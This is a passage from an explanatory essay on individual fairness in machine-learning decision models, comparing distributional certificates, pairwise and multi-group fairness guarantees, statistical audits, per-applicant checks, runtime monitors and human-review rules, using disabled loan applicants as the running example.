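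The developer can't extend this protection to rare people without also giving impossible people more influence. A radius of 0.5 would lower the limit for the 1% group at distance 5 to 0.38, but impossible people 5 units away could then make up 10% of a population. Raising p reduces the influence of distant people, whether rare or impossible. At p = 2 and γ = 0.1, the auditor can move only 1% of the population a distance of 1, so the 1% group loses its protection even at that distance. At p = ∞, the ball gives no protection to a group further than γ from everyone else.

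### Guarantees for most pairs

One reply is to require fairness between most pairs of real people, rather than over distributions near the data. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) consider two people drawn at random from the true population. A model passes if there is at most probability α that the gap between its outputs for them exceeds their fair-metric distance plus a small allowance. Unrealistic individuals, such as three-year-old billionaires, have no influence because they are not in the population.

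Rothblum and Yona relax the original condition because a sample isn't enough to establish it. They also prove that requiring perfect fairness can make an easy learning task practically impossible. In their construction, one metric gives everyone a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite label, while another places all people far apart. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. A learner that must never be unfair therefore has to assume the counterparts exist, and its error rate is close to one half.

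The relaxed guarantee also covers every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody named in advance. A person counts as badly treated if the model violates the condition between them and more than a share α₂ of the population. At most a share α/α₂ of people can be badly treated in this sense. For example, if α = 1% and α₂ = 10%, the condition can be violated between a person and more than 10% of the population for at most 10% of people.

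Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that approximate metric-fairness, which allows violations in a fraction α of random pairs, doesn't protect single individuals or small groups. Unusual people get even less protection than the size of their group implies, because few others are comparable to them. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of applicants, the applicants comparable to them make up another 1%, and everyone else is too different for the condition to apply. A random pair contains one person from each set with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02%. The model could therefore reject every wheelchair user and accept every comparable applicant while using only a fiftieth of the violations allowed when α is 1%.

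### Guarantees for many groups

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum aim to protect smaller groups. Their condition, metric multifairness, uses a large collection of comparison sets, each made up of pairs of people. In every set, the average difference between the outputs for the two people in a pair may exceed the average distance between them by at most a small τ. One set might pair disabled applicants who have steady incomes with non-disabled applicants who have similar incomes. The sets can overlap, and there can be millions of them, as long as each is defined by a simple rule, such as a combination of a few features.

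If the people in a set are close on average, most pairs in it are also protected individually. With an average distance of 0.02 and τ = 0.03, Markov's inequality again implies that for at least 90% of pairs, the output gap exceeds the distance by at most 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. It may exceed the distance by more for the remaining 10%.

The number of human similarity judgements the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so adding sets takes little extra data. But it is also inversely proportional to the share of pairs in the smallest set. Protecting a set that contains 0.02% of pairs, like the one for wheelchair users above, takes 50 times as many judgements as protecting one that contains 1%.

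A regulator can avoid most of that problem by choosing which pairs to ask about. If half of the pairs come from wheelchair users and comparable applicants, that set is no longer small. Kim and colleagues assume deliberate sampling like this. It seems the most promising remedy for groups that somebody can name and recruit, but it does little for Treviranus's N of 1.

A developer could also give each group its own Wasserstein ball, centred on that group's records. The cap then applies directly to the group's average violation, regardless of the group's share of the population or its distance from other people. But one member's violation can still exceed the cap. In a group of ten with a cap of 0.042, one member could have a violation of up to 0.42.

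Small groups also make the statistical guarantee very imprecise. For the repaired certificate with λ fixed in advance, the sampling margin for a group with ten recorded members is about 0.39. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000 members, so if a group makes up 1% of the population, the file would need about 1.5 million people. Dividing people by combinations of traits produces even smaller groups, and OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) warns that covering all such combinations may be unachievable.

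### Statistical audits

*Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical test that an auditor can use on a model they didn't build. The auditor starts with a sample of people with known labels and, for each person, uses gradient search to look for a comparable person on whom the model does worse. The auditor divides the loss at the end of the search by the loss at the start and averages these ratios over the sample. A fair model should have an average close to 1.

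Maity and colleagues set the threshold at 1.25, adapting the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. To allow for chance, the auditor subtracts a margin from the average before comparing it with the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people have an average ratio of 1.40 with a standard deviation of 2. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin is 1.645 × 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.10. Subtracting it leaves about 1.30, which is above 1.25, so the auditor concludes that the model is unfair.

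Such an audit can detect widespread unfairness, but it can miss severe unfairness to a few people. If the ratio is 20 for 1% of people and 1 for everyone else, the average is 1.19, which is below the threshold of 1.25, so even an unlimited sample would not reveal the unfairness. The average would exceed the threshold only if the ratio for that 1% were above 26, or above 251 for a group of 0.1%.

As in SenSR, the gradient search can miss the worst comparable person. Maity and colleagues accept this because stopping the search after a set time gives reproducible results and lets them control the rate of false alarms. The earlier test by Xue, Yurochkin and Sun avoids the problem by comparing every possible person, but it works only when the features have finitely many values.

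Despite both limitations, an auditor can still study a rare group on purpose. For example, she can recruit 500 wheelchair users and run the same test on them alone, so the other 99% of applicants don't dilute the average. As with metric multifairness, she has to know which group to look for.

### Checking each applicant

The remaining reply is to check each real person when the model makes a decision about them. Wicker and colleagues compute the interval bound for one person in about two passes through the network, and they suggest using it for real-time decision support. The model's decision goes ahead if the bound on an applicant's local violation is at most ε, and otherwise a human reviews the case.

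This check uses no average and no radius, so a rare applicant gets the same protection as a typical one. No one has to decide in advance who is realistic, because impossible people such as the three-year-old never apply. Wicker and colleagues object that local certificates don't cover unseen individuals, but the lender has seen the applicant by the time it decides. Impossible people can still affect the result if the check compares the applicant with them, so the developer should restrict the box around each applicant to plausible feature values where possible. The box must still cover every value of the sensitive features.

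The distributional certificate is still useful for planning, because it gives an upper limit on how many people will fail the check. If C is a valid certificate and t is the check's threshold, at most a fraction C/t of any population in the ball will need human review. The Income network had an average bound of 0.002 on its test people, so at most about 4% of them could exceed a threshold of 0.05. The certificate of 0.042 would allow up to 84% to fail in the worst population. For the network that only ignored the sex column, the average bound was 0.999, so almost everybody would need human review. The check is practical only for networks that developers have trained to have narrow intervals.

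Another kind of check compares only real people, so it never considers impossible ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that run alongside a deployed model and look for earlier inputs that were similar to the current one but led to a different output. The monitors don't need access to the network's inner workings. But they can't raise an alarm for the first applicant of a very unusual kind, because there is no similar earlier input to compare that applicant with.

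*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks conditional probabilities, such as the approval rate within a group, and shows them to a human overseer in real time. It suits groups that appear often. If a lender has 1,000 applicants a day, a person with the three uncommon traits described above appears about once every eight days, and an estimate of their approval rate would take years to stabilize.

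A decision can have a low local violation and still be wrong, because the model may give an unusual applicant and everyone similar the same wrong score. OCAD University therefore recommends separately testing whether a new case resembles the training examples, and having a human handle the cases that don't. This test finds people the model has learned little about, while the local check finds unequal treatment of similar people. Neither detects when an applicant's relevant work experience is missing from the file.

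Cen and Raghavan argue for a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. When a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only after ruling this out with enough confidence. The confidence required depends on the possible harm, how much relevant information about the person the model uses, and how uncertain its prediction remains. High average accuracy is not enough to justify the decision. The right doesn't let people cancel a decision just because they dislike it, and a decision-maker who respects the right can still make a mistake.

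Canada has adopted a stronger rule in a voluntary national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), whose technical committee Treviranus chaired. Organisations that follow it must get informed consent from people with disabilities before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions, and must give them access to an equivalent alternative. The alternative must match the automated process in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. Without this requirement, a lender could follow the standard and still disadvantage unusual applicants by sending them to a slow manual queue.

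OCAD University notes that human decision-makers may also be biased against atypical cases, that reviewers need enough knowledge to judge unusual ones, and that their attention drifts when errors are rare. It suggests occasionally adding artificial cases with known answers to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

The rule that selects people for review can also break individual fairness. Any cutoff will separate some nearly identical applicants, so one gets an automated decision and the other a human one. If the distance test uses an ordinary norm, a disability recorded in its own column puts an applicant further from the data, so disabled applicants go to review more often than otherwise comparable ones. Under the Canadian standard, anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision can request a human alternative. This removes the cutoff's worst effect, because an applicant just inside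 it can still ask for the review that a nearly identical applicant received automatically.
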